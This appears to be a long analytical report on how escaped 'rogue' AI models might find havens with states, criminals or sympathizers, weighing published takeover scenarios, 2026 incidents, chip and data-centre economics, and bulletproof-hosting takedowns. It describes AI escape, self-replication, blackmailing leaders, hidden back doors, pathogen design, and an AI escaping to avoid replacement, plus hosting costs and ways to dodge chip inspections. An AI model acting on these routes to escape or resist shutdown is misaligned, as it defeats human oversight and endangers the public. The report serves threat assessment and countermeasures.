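In an arrangement between an AI and a host, the host might end up controlling the AI, the AI might end up controlling the host, or the two might bargain because each needs the other.

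| Outcome | Who gains power | What pressure on the host could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The host controls the AI | The host | A shutdown, if the host gives in |
| The AI controls the host | The AI, at first only over what the host owns | Little, because the host's leaders no longer decide |
| They bargain | Both, in shares that may shift | A better offer or a threat might split them |

If the host stays in control, the AI survives without gaining power of its own. This might still be bad for other countries, because a government would be using a capable model without any of the limits its developer had set. It might even be wrong to call such a system rogue, since the host would claim to be its lawful operator and the host's own courts would presumably agree.

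If the AI takes control of the host state, it has a headquarters in Karnofsky's full sense. It could take control by blackmailing leaders, taking over weapons, or doing so much of the government's work that nobody could run the country without it. Unless the AI had taken over a major power or could expand from a smaller one, it would still be far from disempowering humanity, because it would command only a small state's resources.

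A bargain between a rogue AI and its host could collapse even though both would gain from keeping it, because neither can check the other's promises. The host could secretly keep a spare copy of the weights to experiment on, and the AI could hide back doors in the host's software. Their relative strength also changes as the AI takes on more of the host's work, because switching it off becomes more disruptive. A host that sees this coming has a reason to impose limits early, and an AI that expects those limits has a reason to act before they arrive.

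Outsiders could try to hasten the collapse. Suppose a host earns $2 billion a year from its AI and expects the arrangement to last another five years. Ignoring interest, it would want at least $10 billion to hand the system over. If other governments persuaded it that they would destroy the site within two years, its minimum price would fall to $4 billion. This works only if the host is still able to hand the system over. Once the AI controls the host, the same threat could push the host and the AI closer together. Outsiders may not be able to tell which of the three outcomes has occurred, since all they may see is a guarded building.

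Histories of states that sheltered armed groups offer some evidence on how often sponsors stay in control, although no sponsor could copy the group it sheltered.

### How people help in the written scenarios

In *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) describes a scenario in which people launch most of the rogue AIs. It branches off from *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario about a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival. In mid-2026, in Ånestrand's version, a developer publishes the weights of a model that can replicate itself. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with some cryptocurrency and a mission.

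By November 2026 about 100,000 instances are running. About 70% of them try to earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare with resources from states, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% have destructive ones. The money-makers are the most numerous because people give them starting funds and they spend most of their income on more computing. Governments could eliminate the whole population only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much.

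Early in 2027 China steals a far stronger model, Agent-2, and the United States lets copies of it carry out cyberattacks. Some of these copies rent computing power from cloud companies. Staff at one provider notice large cryptocurrency purchases and unusually demanding workloads, and realise that the customer may be Agent-2. If they reported it, the authorities would probably confiscate the model and pay nothing, so an employee, or the company itself, copies the weights and sells access on the dark web.

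This is the most believable example of protection in any of the scenarios, because it doesn't depend on anyone sympathising with the AI or being deceived by it. The provider's staff learn the truth and make things worse because they can profit from what they know, and the law offers them nothing for reporting it. A reward might have changed their decision.

Governments in the scenario then make cloud companies check their customers' identities. Many governments also outlaw paying or helping rogue AIs, but some countries welcome the extra labour. The rogue AI population reaches about 1 million in early 2027, which implies that it has doubled roughly every six weeks since November. Growth then slows, and the population reaches 1.7 million by mid-2027.

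None of those 1.7 million comes close to ruling anyone. A terrorist group uses a small number of copies to design a pathogen, but needs several months because its equipment is outdated and laboratory work is slow. The serious challenge to human control comes in October 2027 from a single model, Agent-4, which escapes from OpenBrain when it learns that a safer AI will replace it, and then builds a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly developing a superintelligence they can trust, and by introducing secure hardware that rogue AIs cannot use. Agent-5 is weaker than its opponents, but each side could destroy the other, and it negotiates a settlement that gives it territory in space.

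In a LessWrong comment on *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, one reader objected that the scenario underestimated how much early effort AIs would put into building groups of loyal humans. Ånestrand replied that Agent-2 was too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million, and that human power bases would be interesting to explore. His first point does not quite answer the objection, since even one million AIs could organise a great many people. The scenario includes a movement for AI rights, with several hundred thousand AIs and a few million human activists, but gives the movement little influence over the ending.

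Before publishing the timeline, Ånestrand compared four other scenarios in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*. He was looking for ideas and did not try to judge which was most plausible. People help the AI in three of them, in quite different ways.

In the scenario *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), an AI uses criminal groups and cults as accomplices. The model, U3, secretly gains control of its developer's computers, gives itself to spies and escapes onto the internet from an insecure cloud server. It designs pathogens and tricks scientists into testing them by presenting the work as a search for an Alzheimer's cure. Before releasing the pathogens in 30 cities, it vaccinates criminal groups and cults that it can easily manipulate. They help it build an industrial base faster than the other survivors can rebuild theirs, and U3 then offers those survivors vaccines in exchange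 for surrender.

The gangs and cults supply the physical labour U3 lacks, but its most important host is its developer. U3 does most of its self-improvement on the company's machines, using the company's electricity and research budget. The company is an unwitting accomplice with better resources than any cult, and U3 can send copies elsewhere without giving up its position there. Clymer's plot conflicts with Karnofsky's later view on the use of pathogens. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky called a bioweapon one of the worst strategies open to an AI, because it would make everyone angry and alert without taking over anything.

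In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, an AI called Clippy raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme and takes control of a billion devices through a flaw in Linux. Governments then try to lock down the internet. The companies that obey go offline, which causes an immediate global recession, but many other networks keep running. People under quarantine resist, and so do some governments, a few of which denounce the lockdown as a Western provocation and an act of war.

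Those governments protect Clippy because the attempt to stop it visibly harms them and comes from countries they distrust. They can do this without liking Clippy or even believing that it exists. The story ends with self-replicating nanomachines, which many readers will find hard to take seriously, but the political reaction does not depend on them. A much weaker AI could benefit from the same reaction.

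In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an AI called ALICE tries to bargain early. It escapes from Google DeepMind, makes threats and attacks public infrastructure. Riots follow, and some people begin to worship it as a god. Within days ALICE contacts the American president with demands, possibly for more computing, money and materials for robots. The head of DeepMind has already announced the escape, so ALICE loses little secrecy by contacting the president.

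*AI and Leviathan* describes a contrasting scenario in which weak AIs leak onto the internet and behave like an intelligent computer virus, and governments react by nationalising computing and telecommunications. Strong states later use AI to conquer failed neighbours. Such conquests would make lawless territory scarcer. A rogue AI that had relied on that territory would lose its haven, though one inside a strong state might be better off.

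### Ånestrand's 2026 and the real one

Because Ånestrand published his dates in May 2025, readers can compare his account of 2026 with what companies and journalists reported that year.

| In the scenario, by November 2026 | In reports, by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model that can replicate itself has existed since early in the year | Anthropic tested models that could do many of the steps but struggled with the whole process |
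| Rogue AIs have spread openly since the middle of the year | Companies disclosed break-ins, but nobody confirmed a lasting escape |
| About 100,000 instances are running | Nobody confirmed a rogue population of any size |
| People launch most of them, usually to earn money | Symantec captured the instructions of a criminal agent that its makers designed to run unattended |

Some headlines resemble the scenario, such as ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), from July, but the agents in that case had broken out of a test and had not set themselves up elsewhere. On 1 September, Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, still treated an escape as a future possibility. In October, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguished four types of event: breaking into a system, breaking out of one, full escape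 and infiltration by an insider. He wrote that the first two had happened and the other two were hypothetical, though perhaps close.

In Ånestrand's scenario, the public knows about the rogue AIs within months and governments set up teams to hunt them. A secret population might exist, but it would therefore not make his dates correct.

He may prove to have been less than a year early. Anthropic's October warning about small self-copying models drew on tests of models with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) or fewer. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), the tests included replication across a simplified network, and the company thought such models might do this unaided by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber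 Security Centre, thought the company was exaggerating somewhat and said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis.

The closest real match to Ånestrand's money-makers is an attacker's agent that sent its complete instructions to a Symantec honeypot in the summer of 2026. The honeypot was a decoy that the security firm had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The agent had about 74 tools, and its makers had authorised it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Its instructions were to find exposed AI models and use them for its own reasoning at their owners' expense, steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency on victims' machines, and reinfect any that had been cleaned.

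According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec said the design seemed "meant to sustain itself", with each break-in able to support the next. Nobody saw this happen. The decoy did not run the attacker's tools, and Symantec did not say how many people were behind the agent or how many victims it had. The agent used other people's models where it found them and had no weights of its own to copy elsewhere, so an owner who closed the exposed service would have cut it off from that model.

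The case gives some support to Ånestrand's guess that people would send out AIs for profit, and to his reasons for it. So does Nigerian Tribune's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*, which lists the year's break-ins by AIs that no human had directed but says that attacks directed by humans were much more common. However, an AI that a criminal uses as a tool is not part of a rogue population, even if the criminal rarely checks on it.

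Ånestrand seems to have been less accurate about where trouble would start. He expected it to begin when a developer released a capable model for anyone to use, but the July incident began with an unreleased model on its developer's own computers.

### Why a scenario is not a forecast

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable. If a scenario needs six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all six happening is 0.8^6, or about 26%. Most of the scenarios above have many more than six steps, and few readers would give every step an 80% chance.

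Even if each story about the danger is unlikely, the danger itself may not be small. If there were ten independent routes to the same result, each with a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 26%. A reader who rejects Gwern's nanomachines or Clymer's cults has ruled out one route, and would need a separate argument to show that no other exists.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that much of *AI 2027* was guesswork, although they had researched it extensively. While they were working on it, Kokotajlo's median date for the start of very rapid AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that they kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing everything would have been annoying. The single most likely year can still be unlikely, as it would be if 2027 had a 20%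 chance and every other year had less.

In Clymer's scenario, U3 releases its pathogens in June 2026, but no such attack happened that month. The missed date counts against his timetable, but it is weak evidence about whether the mechanism could work, including whether an AI could recruit a cult.

Agreement between scenarios is also weaker evidence than it seems, because scenario writers read each other's work. Ånestrand studied four earlier stories specifically to find material for his own. If most scenarios include a helpful criminal or an uncooperative government, this may mean only that they are easy to imagine. After the incidents of 2026, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider AIs that spread by themselves. Her only estimate of the likelihood, given to Geo News, was that "it's not zero, but nor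 is it guaranteed".

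## Data on chips and data centres: what a protector could run

A protector hosting a rogue AI would have to buy, rent or steal chips with enough memory to hold the model, and then pay for electricity. Hardware data therefore put rough limits on which models each kind of protector could run and how many copies, though they cannot show whether anyone would want to protect a rogue AI.

### A one-terabyte model on one server

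Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), which is a reasonable starting point. For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights must be in the fast memory attached to the chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lists 80 gigabytes of memory for its H100 chip, 141 for the H200 and about 180 for the B200. One terabyte takes 13 H100s, eight H200s or six B200s. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a single server of H200s or B200s is enough.

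Smuggling cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply prices of about $25,000 to $50,000 per chip, or $200,000 to $400,000 for eight. C4ADS, a nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, traced 56 chips that Chinese institutions bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

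Nvidia rates its eight-chip servers at up to about 10 kilowatts with H200s and 14 with B200s. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a server drawing 10 kilowatts all year costs about $13,000, which is little compared with the price of the server.

A server can run many tasks at once with one loaded set of weights, but each task needs extra memory for its text. If a long task needs 7 gigabytes, which is plausible for a model designed to save memory, eight H200s could run 18 tasks in the 128 gigabytes left after loading the weights. Eight B200s would have 440 gigabytes left and could run 62. If a less memory-efficient model needed 50 gigabytes per task, the numbers would fall to two and eight. A full server might run each task slowly.

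Each of these tasks could count as a copy of the AI in the sense used so far, since each can pursue its own work, but they all stop when somebody unplugs the server.

The estimate is less certain for closed models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their best ones. A five-terabyte model would need five H200 servers, costing $1 million to $2 million. Storing the weights less precisely might halve the memory needed, with some loss of quality. The small models in Anthropic's October warning are far easier to host. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 30 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single H100, and a compressed version could run on a good gaming computer.

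### A server, a hall and a national cluster

Three hypothetical hosts show how much scale matters. The first is a sympathizer with one server. The second is a criminal firm with 1,200 chips in a rented hall. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that listings on Chinese online marketplaces for servers with export-controlled chips offered about that many chips on average, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The third is a state with 100,000 chips, the upper end of Barnett's range for training a leading model.

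| | Sympathizer's server | Criminal firm's hall | National cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| Price of the servers | $200,000–400,000 | $30–60 million | $2.5–5 billion |
| Maximum power, without cooling | 10–14 kilowatts | 1.5–2.1 megawatts | 125–175 megawatts |
| Tasks at once | 18–62 | 2,700–9,300 | 225,000–775,000 |
| Time for a training run that takes 10,000 chips 100 days | 342 years | 2.3 years | 10 days |
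| Time for a training run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days | 3,400 years | 23 years | 100 days |

The training times assume that a tenth of the chips would take ten times as long. This overstates what small hosts could do, since they might not have enough memory to attempt the run at all.

A sympathizer could keep a system running, but few people have $300,000 to spend on a server, and few homes have an electricity supply that can easily power one. An employee with access to a company's machines is more likely to host a large model. Someone of ordinary means could still run a small one.

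Suppose a server with H200s costs $300,000 and lasts five years. With electricity, it costs about $200 a day, or $11 for each of its 18 tasks. If each task earned $20 a day, the server would make about $58,000 a year in profit, and the sympathizer would need five years to save for a second one. At the same margin, the hall's 150 servers would make nearly $9 million a year before rent and wages. The return on each dollar is the same, but $9 million could pay for technicians, lawyers and a second site. The $20 is a guess, and competition could lower it, since anyone with a server can offer an open model's work.

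With B200s, the hall could serve 9,300 tasks, which is close to the 10,000 copies in the earlier model's haven. A criminal business with tens of millions of dollars might therefore be enough to support a haven of that kind.

Only the national cluster could train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time. But the hall's operators could create a successor by training an existing model further, which usually takes far less computing, to make it better at fraud or at avoiding detection.

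### Who has the chips

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same amount of calculation. By this measure, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputers, despite their strength in traditional ones.

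Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Figures for China may be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese systems as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems.

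Concentration makes most chips easier to watch, but a haven needs only a small share. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The national cluster in the table would be 0.5% of that, and the criminal firm's hall would be 0.006%. Even if observers accounted for 99% of the world's chips, the rest would be enough for two of the national clusters.

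### Smuggled and rented chips

The best-studied chips outside official control are those smuggled into China despite American export rules. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, and roughly equals what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

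Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first adds up alleged diversions from legitimate suppliers, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diversions have been detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells. The central results, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the methods share some evidence.

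Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Much remains unclear even in the well-documented case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The US government has since put the company on a trade blacklist, citing the risk that chips could reach unauthorized users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

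This evidence shows that private buyers can get enough chips for the criminal firm's hall, though none of it shows chips going to a rogue AI. One Chinese seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. But an order for about 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. A firm that bought its chips in six smaller orders might avoid an inspection.

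Renting computing power avoids moving any hardware. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its AI computing power by renting it abroad. In November 2026 the United States barred data centres in other countries from renting Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 800 H100s without a licence. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the new rule would push smuggling into other countries, and that Washington still lacked a general way to see who was buying large numbers of chips. That lack of oversight would also help a rogue AI's front company. The company would have less reason to smuggle than a Chinese one, because it could register in a country where the purchase was legal.

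### Data centres outside the United States

A government that wants to shelter an AI needs a data centre it can control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined who runs data centres outside the United States. Starting in the second quarter of 2024, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign" computing projects, and searched by hand where it gave no clear answer. They checked every entry themselves and took no information directly from the AI's summaries. By the third quarter they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few projects published their number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

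| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company or body, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common among the projects. Nearly all those described as supercomputers had at least some public ownership, while ordinary data centres were mostly private. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

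The operator's nationality matters because governments can claim authority over their own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues combined their results with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and calculated that American law might reach 76% of the world's capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Replacing the 54% with Epoch AI's 72% for AI computing gives about 85%, or 81% if American companies operate nothing in China.

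These figures are better evidence about criminals than about states. An American operator that discovers a rogue AI among its customers in Nairobi or São Paulo would probably obey an American order to remove it, and the local government would have little reason to object. If the local government wanted to keep the AI, it could send police to seize the building. Richardson and colleagues themselves distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies change how they operate.

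A government that seized the building would lose the operator's engineers, its software support and probably its access to new chips. A state that already ran its own data centre would lose less by refusing American demands, but outside China only 11% of investment had a confirmed domestic operator. The true share may be higher, since some of the unidentified operators are probably domestic. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. With these data centres, the countries could resist pressure from either power, but most of them have close ties with Washington that they would be reluctant to risk.

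Russia has more reason to defy the United States but has had trouble building. Its rate of reported delays, cancellations and similar setbacks was 36%, the highest in the dataset, compared with 12% overall. China is the exception, with millions of chips and its own operators, and the dataset probably understates its capacity because so little information is public. The data also predate the May 2025 agreements to build very large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

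### How a haven ages

A haven that could not buy more chips would gradually lose the ones it had. One failure could stop a model that runs on a single server. If one of the sympathizer's eight H200s breaks, the other seven have 987 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for a one-terabyte model. If each chip has a 5% chance of failing in a year, a figure chosen for illustration, there is a 66% chance that all eight last the year. The sympathizer could compress the model to fit on seven chips, or use eight B200s, which could still hold the full model after two failures.

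Larger hosts can take parts from broken servers to repair others. At the same failure rate, a national cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about 77,000 working after five years. Power and cooling may be more urgent, because the failure of a few transformers, generators or cooling systems can stop a whole site. Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. According to Brookings, the attacks interrupted their power, and fire suppression then caused water damage. A haven under sanctions would have to find replacements for such equipment as well as for chips.

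The haven's share of global computing power would shrink much faster than its hardware wore out. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a lower figure of 2.6-fold for the latest year. At the lower rate, a cluster that starts with 0.5% of the world's computing power would have 0.19% after one year and 0.03% after three, even if none of its chips failed. To keep its share through the first year, it would need another 160,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the central estimate for all computing power smuggled to China through 2025.

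The comparison is worse for the kind of work a rogue AI would do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year, because newer chips have better memory and communication, which simple counts of calculations don't measure. A haven with old chips would lack these improvements.

China is the only likely source of replacement chips that does not depend on American permission. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Beijing would have to take scarce chips from its own companies to supply another state's haven.

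An isolated haven would also be stuck with an ageing model, and models that anyone can download may soon match it. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its late 2024 estimate was about a year, and the gap may have changed since. If the gap is still only a few months, a host that takes in a stolen model for its abilities will soon be able to get similar abilities legally. The host would then have less reason to protect the stolen model, unless the AI had made itself useful in other ways.

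Better algorithms help a haven by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. The criminal firm's hall would take 2.3 years to complete a training run that takes 10,000 chips 100 days. With methods from a year later, the low estimate implies it would get the same result in about nine months, and the high estimate implies two weeks. The hall could therefore eventually train a model as good as some of today's leading ones without buying more chips.

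Whoever runs the hall would need to learn about the new methods, but researchers publish many of them, and the hall's own AI might discover others. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms just by running, without a large training run. But the hall's opponents would also have better algorithms, and if both sides have the same methods, the opponents keep their growing advantage in chips.

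An old haven could therefore become more dangerous while growing weaker relative to its opponents. Its relative weakness would matter most in a contest for lasting control and less in designing a pathogen, which requires only a certain level of ability. The haven could reach that level with the same old chips as training came to need less compute.

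## Criminal cases: how paid hosts keep illegal networks running

Criminals have paid other people to keep illegal websites and software online since at least the mid-2000s, according to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*. This service, usually called "bulletproof hosting", is sold on the promise to ignore complaints. The companies do not respond to victims or legal filings, according to The Record. Their history offers some evidence of how long a rogue AI might last with a paid host, but it probably understates the protection, because the most detailed records come from hosts that the police caught.

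*CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) describes some bulletproof hosts that have their own networks and others that misuse the services of legitimate hosting companies. CyberBunker had its own data centre, while MaxiDed, the subject of the most detailed study, resold other companies' servers.

### The MaxiDed records

Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses the seized database, which covers January 2011 to May 2018. Two of the researchers worked for the Dutch police. Investigators had been tapping one of MaxiDed's main servers for more than two years before the raid, and the seized records matched what they had intercepted.

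MaxiDed was a marketplace where fourteen outside merchants offered servers they got from ordinary hosting companies. Each offer listed the kinds of abuse it allowed. MaxiDed found the customers, handled their payments and kept 20% of each sale. Of 56,113 offers over the seven years, 14,931 openly allowed some abuse, but only about a fifth of those ever sold. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that a shortage of customers, rather than of servers, limited the business. MaxiDed had about 308,000 accounts, many apparently fake, and only 6,782 customers ever bought anything. Two-thirds of these buyers rented at least one server that allowed abuse.

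Prices were lower than researchers had expected. A typical physical server cost $146 a month if the host allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. Customers paid much more for the activities most likely to bring complaints.

| Riskiest activity the offer allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Closed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
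| Private connections and file-exchange servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Link spam, gambling, counterfeit medicines, ignoring copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Forging the source of traffic, typically for attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

MaxiDed gave its customers little protection for this money. They paid in advance and got no refund if the company that owned the server shut it down. One customer protested that MaxiDed had known what his server was for, and still had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get it back. Customers with risky plans therefore rented for short periods and treated the servers as disposable. Noroozian and colleagues consider "bulletproof" a misleading word for this kind of hosting and prefer "agile abuse enabler".

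Even so, most of the servers ran until the rental period ended. In the riskiest group, 19% closed early and the typical rental was 31 days, which suggests that complaints removed roughly 0.7% of servers a day. In the earlier model of a haven, responders removed 30% of exposed copies a day, more than 40 times that rate. If they removed only 0.7% a day while the copies multiplied at 10% a day, the population would grow almost as fast as it would with no removals. The authorities would surely pursue a rogue AI harder than they pursue spam, but ordinary complaints to hosting companies would not be nearly enough to stop its growth.

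### Profits and weak points

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and made about $280,000, before wages, rent and equipment. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. Its owners also used its servers to run DepFile, a file-sharing service that became a major distributor of child sexual abuse material. DepFile made $4.4 million and never paid its server bills of about $400,000. Even if it had paid them, it would have made nearly six times as much as MaxiDed. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that the owners may have valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap servers.

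The researchers then looked for places where pressure could have stopped the business:

- **Suppliers.** The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers sold, but the merchants could have switched to the others.
- **Merchants.** Two of them made 89% of the abuse-friendly offers. Losing them would have hurt MaxiDed badly, but investigators would probably have needed inside information to identify them.
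- **Payments.** In the early years most of the money came through one payment company, WebMoney. By 2018 customers had paid almost as much in bitcoin, which is harder to block.
- **Costs.** Margins were so thin that a modest rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable.
- **The marketplace itself.** The police did close it, but such operations are difficult to repeat. The merchants lost little and could have taken their servers to another marketplace.

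A rogue AI that rented the server with eight H200 chips described earlier from such a host would pay a markup on the roughly $200 a day it costs to own and run. With a markup of 54%, like the one on MaxiDed's physical servers, the rent would be $308 a day. If the AI earned $20 a day from each of 18 tasks, it would take in $360 and have $52 left. But a host that saw the AI as an exceptional risk might charge 3.5 times the normal price, as MaxiDed's merchants did for the riskiest use. The rent would then be $700 a day, and the AI could pay it only if each task earned about $39.

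### CyberBunker

CyberBunker had better physical protection than MaxiDed but met a similar end. The West German military built the bunker in Traben-Trarbach in the 1970s, and the armed forces' weather service used it until 2012. Herman-Johan Xennt, who had already run a similar business in a Dutch bunker, bought it in 2013, according to Data Center Dynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center*. Its customers allegedly included Wall Street Market, then the world's second-largest online drug market. More than 600 police officers raided the site in September 2019.

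The walls could not protect the servers from the government that controlled the territory.

A court in Trier convicted eight people in December 2021 of forming and belonging to a criminal organization. It acquitted them of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes that customers had allegedly committed through the group's servers, Euronews reported in *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021). The longest sentence was five years and nine months, according to SecurityWeek. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions in September 2023, according to crypto.news' *Cyberbunker leaders face prison as appeal falls flat*.

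After the raid, prosecutors opened 227 further cases against customers but had to drop most of them because they could not identify the people involved, according to *Darknet operators of cyber bunker convicted and sentenced in Germany*. Seizing a rogue AI's host could likewise leave police with the machines but no lead to the copies elsewhere.

The acquittals also suggest that prosecutors may find it easier to prove that a host ran a criminal business than that it helped with a particular crime. A host that rented space to a rogue AI could claim, sometimes truthfully, that it knew nothing about the AI's plans.

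### Sanctions on hosting firms

Governments have also sanctioned hosting firms whose owners they could not easily arrest. The sanctions bar people and companies from dealing with those firms. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* (2025), published on 1 July, announced sanctions on the hosting service Aeza Group. In November, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian host they accused of serving several ransomware groups (gangs that lock victims' files and demand payment).

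According to the Australian Federal Police (2025), the two men who operated Media Land and a sister company sold services to criminals for ten years. That is longer than MaxiDed or CyberBunker lasted. Paul Foster, head of the cybercrime unit at Britain's National Crime Agency, called bulletproof hosting a "digital 'safe haven'" in the agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025). He said the sanctions would inhibit criminals' plans but did not claim they would close the company.

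Aeza's response shows the limits of sanctions. By 19 November, less than five months after the first announcement, the United States and Britain had also sanctioned Hypercore, which they described as a front company for Aeza. Officials accused Aeza of using such companies to rebrand and move its infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*.

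Sanctions can do more when the host depends on people in a cooperative country. *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*, a blog post by the company NameOcean, reports that Dutch authorities made arrests under the national Sanctions Act over the network of Stark Industries, another host. Stark's customers reportedly included a Russian military intelligence unit as well as criminals. Under sanctions law, prosecutors may only have to prove that someone did business with a banned company, not what that person knew about each customer. Sanctions could therefore help governments deter people from supplying a rogue AI's host with chips or repairs, even where governments could not reach the host itself.

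### What happened after takedowns

Police have also attacked botnets directly, with very different results. Botnets run on hijacked computers whose owners usually don't know about the hijacking, like the unwitting hosts of a rogue AI.

Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, emerged around September 2011. By mid-2014 it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware*. The infected machines passed instructions to each other instead of relying on one central server. Investigators from more than ten countries still took control of the botnet, partly by using court orders to redirect the machines to substitute servers when they requested instructions.

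American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running the Gameover Zeus botnet but could not arrest him. The U.S. Department of Justice later described the botnet as "neutralized" while he was still at large. Stopping this network did not require an arrest, though an alleged leader who stays free can start another.

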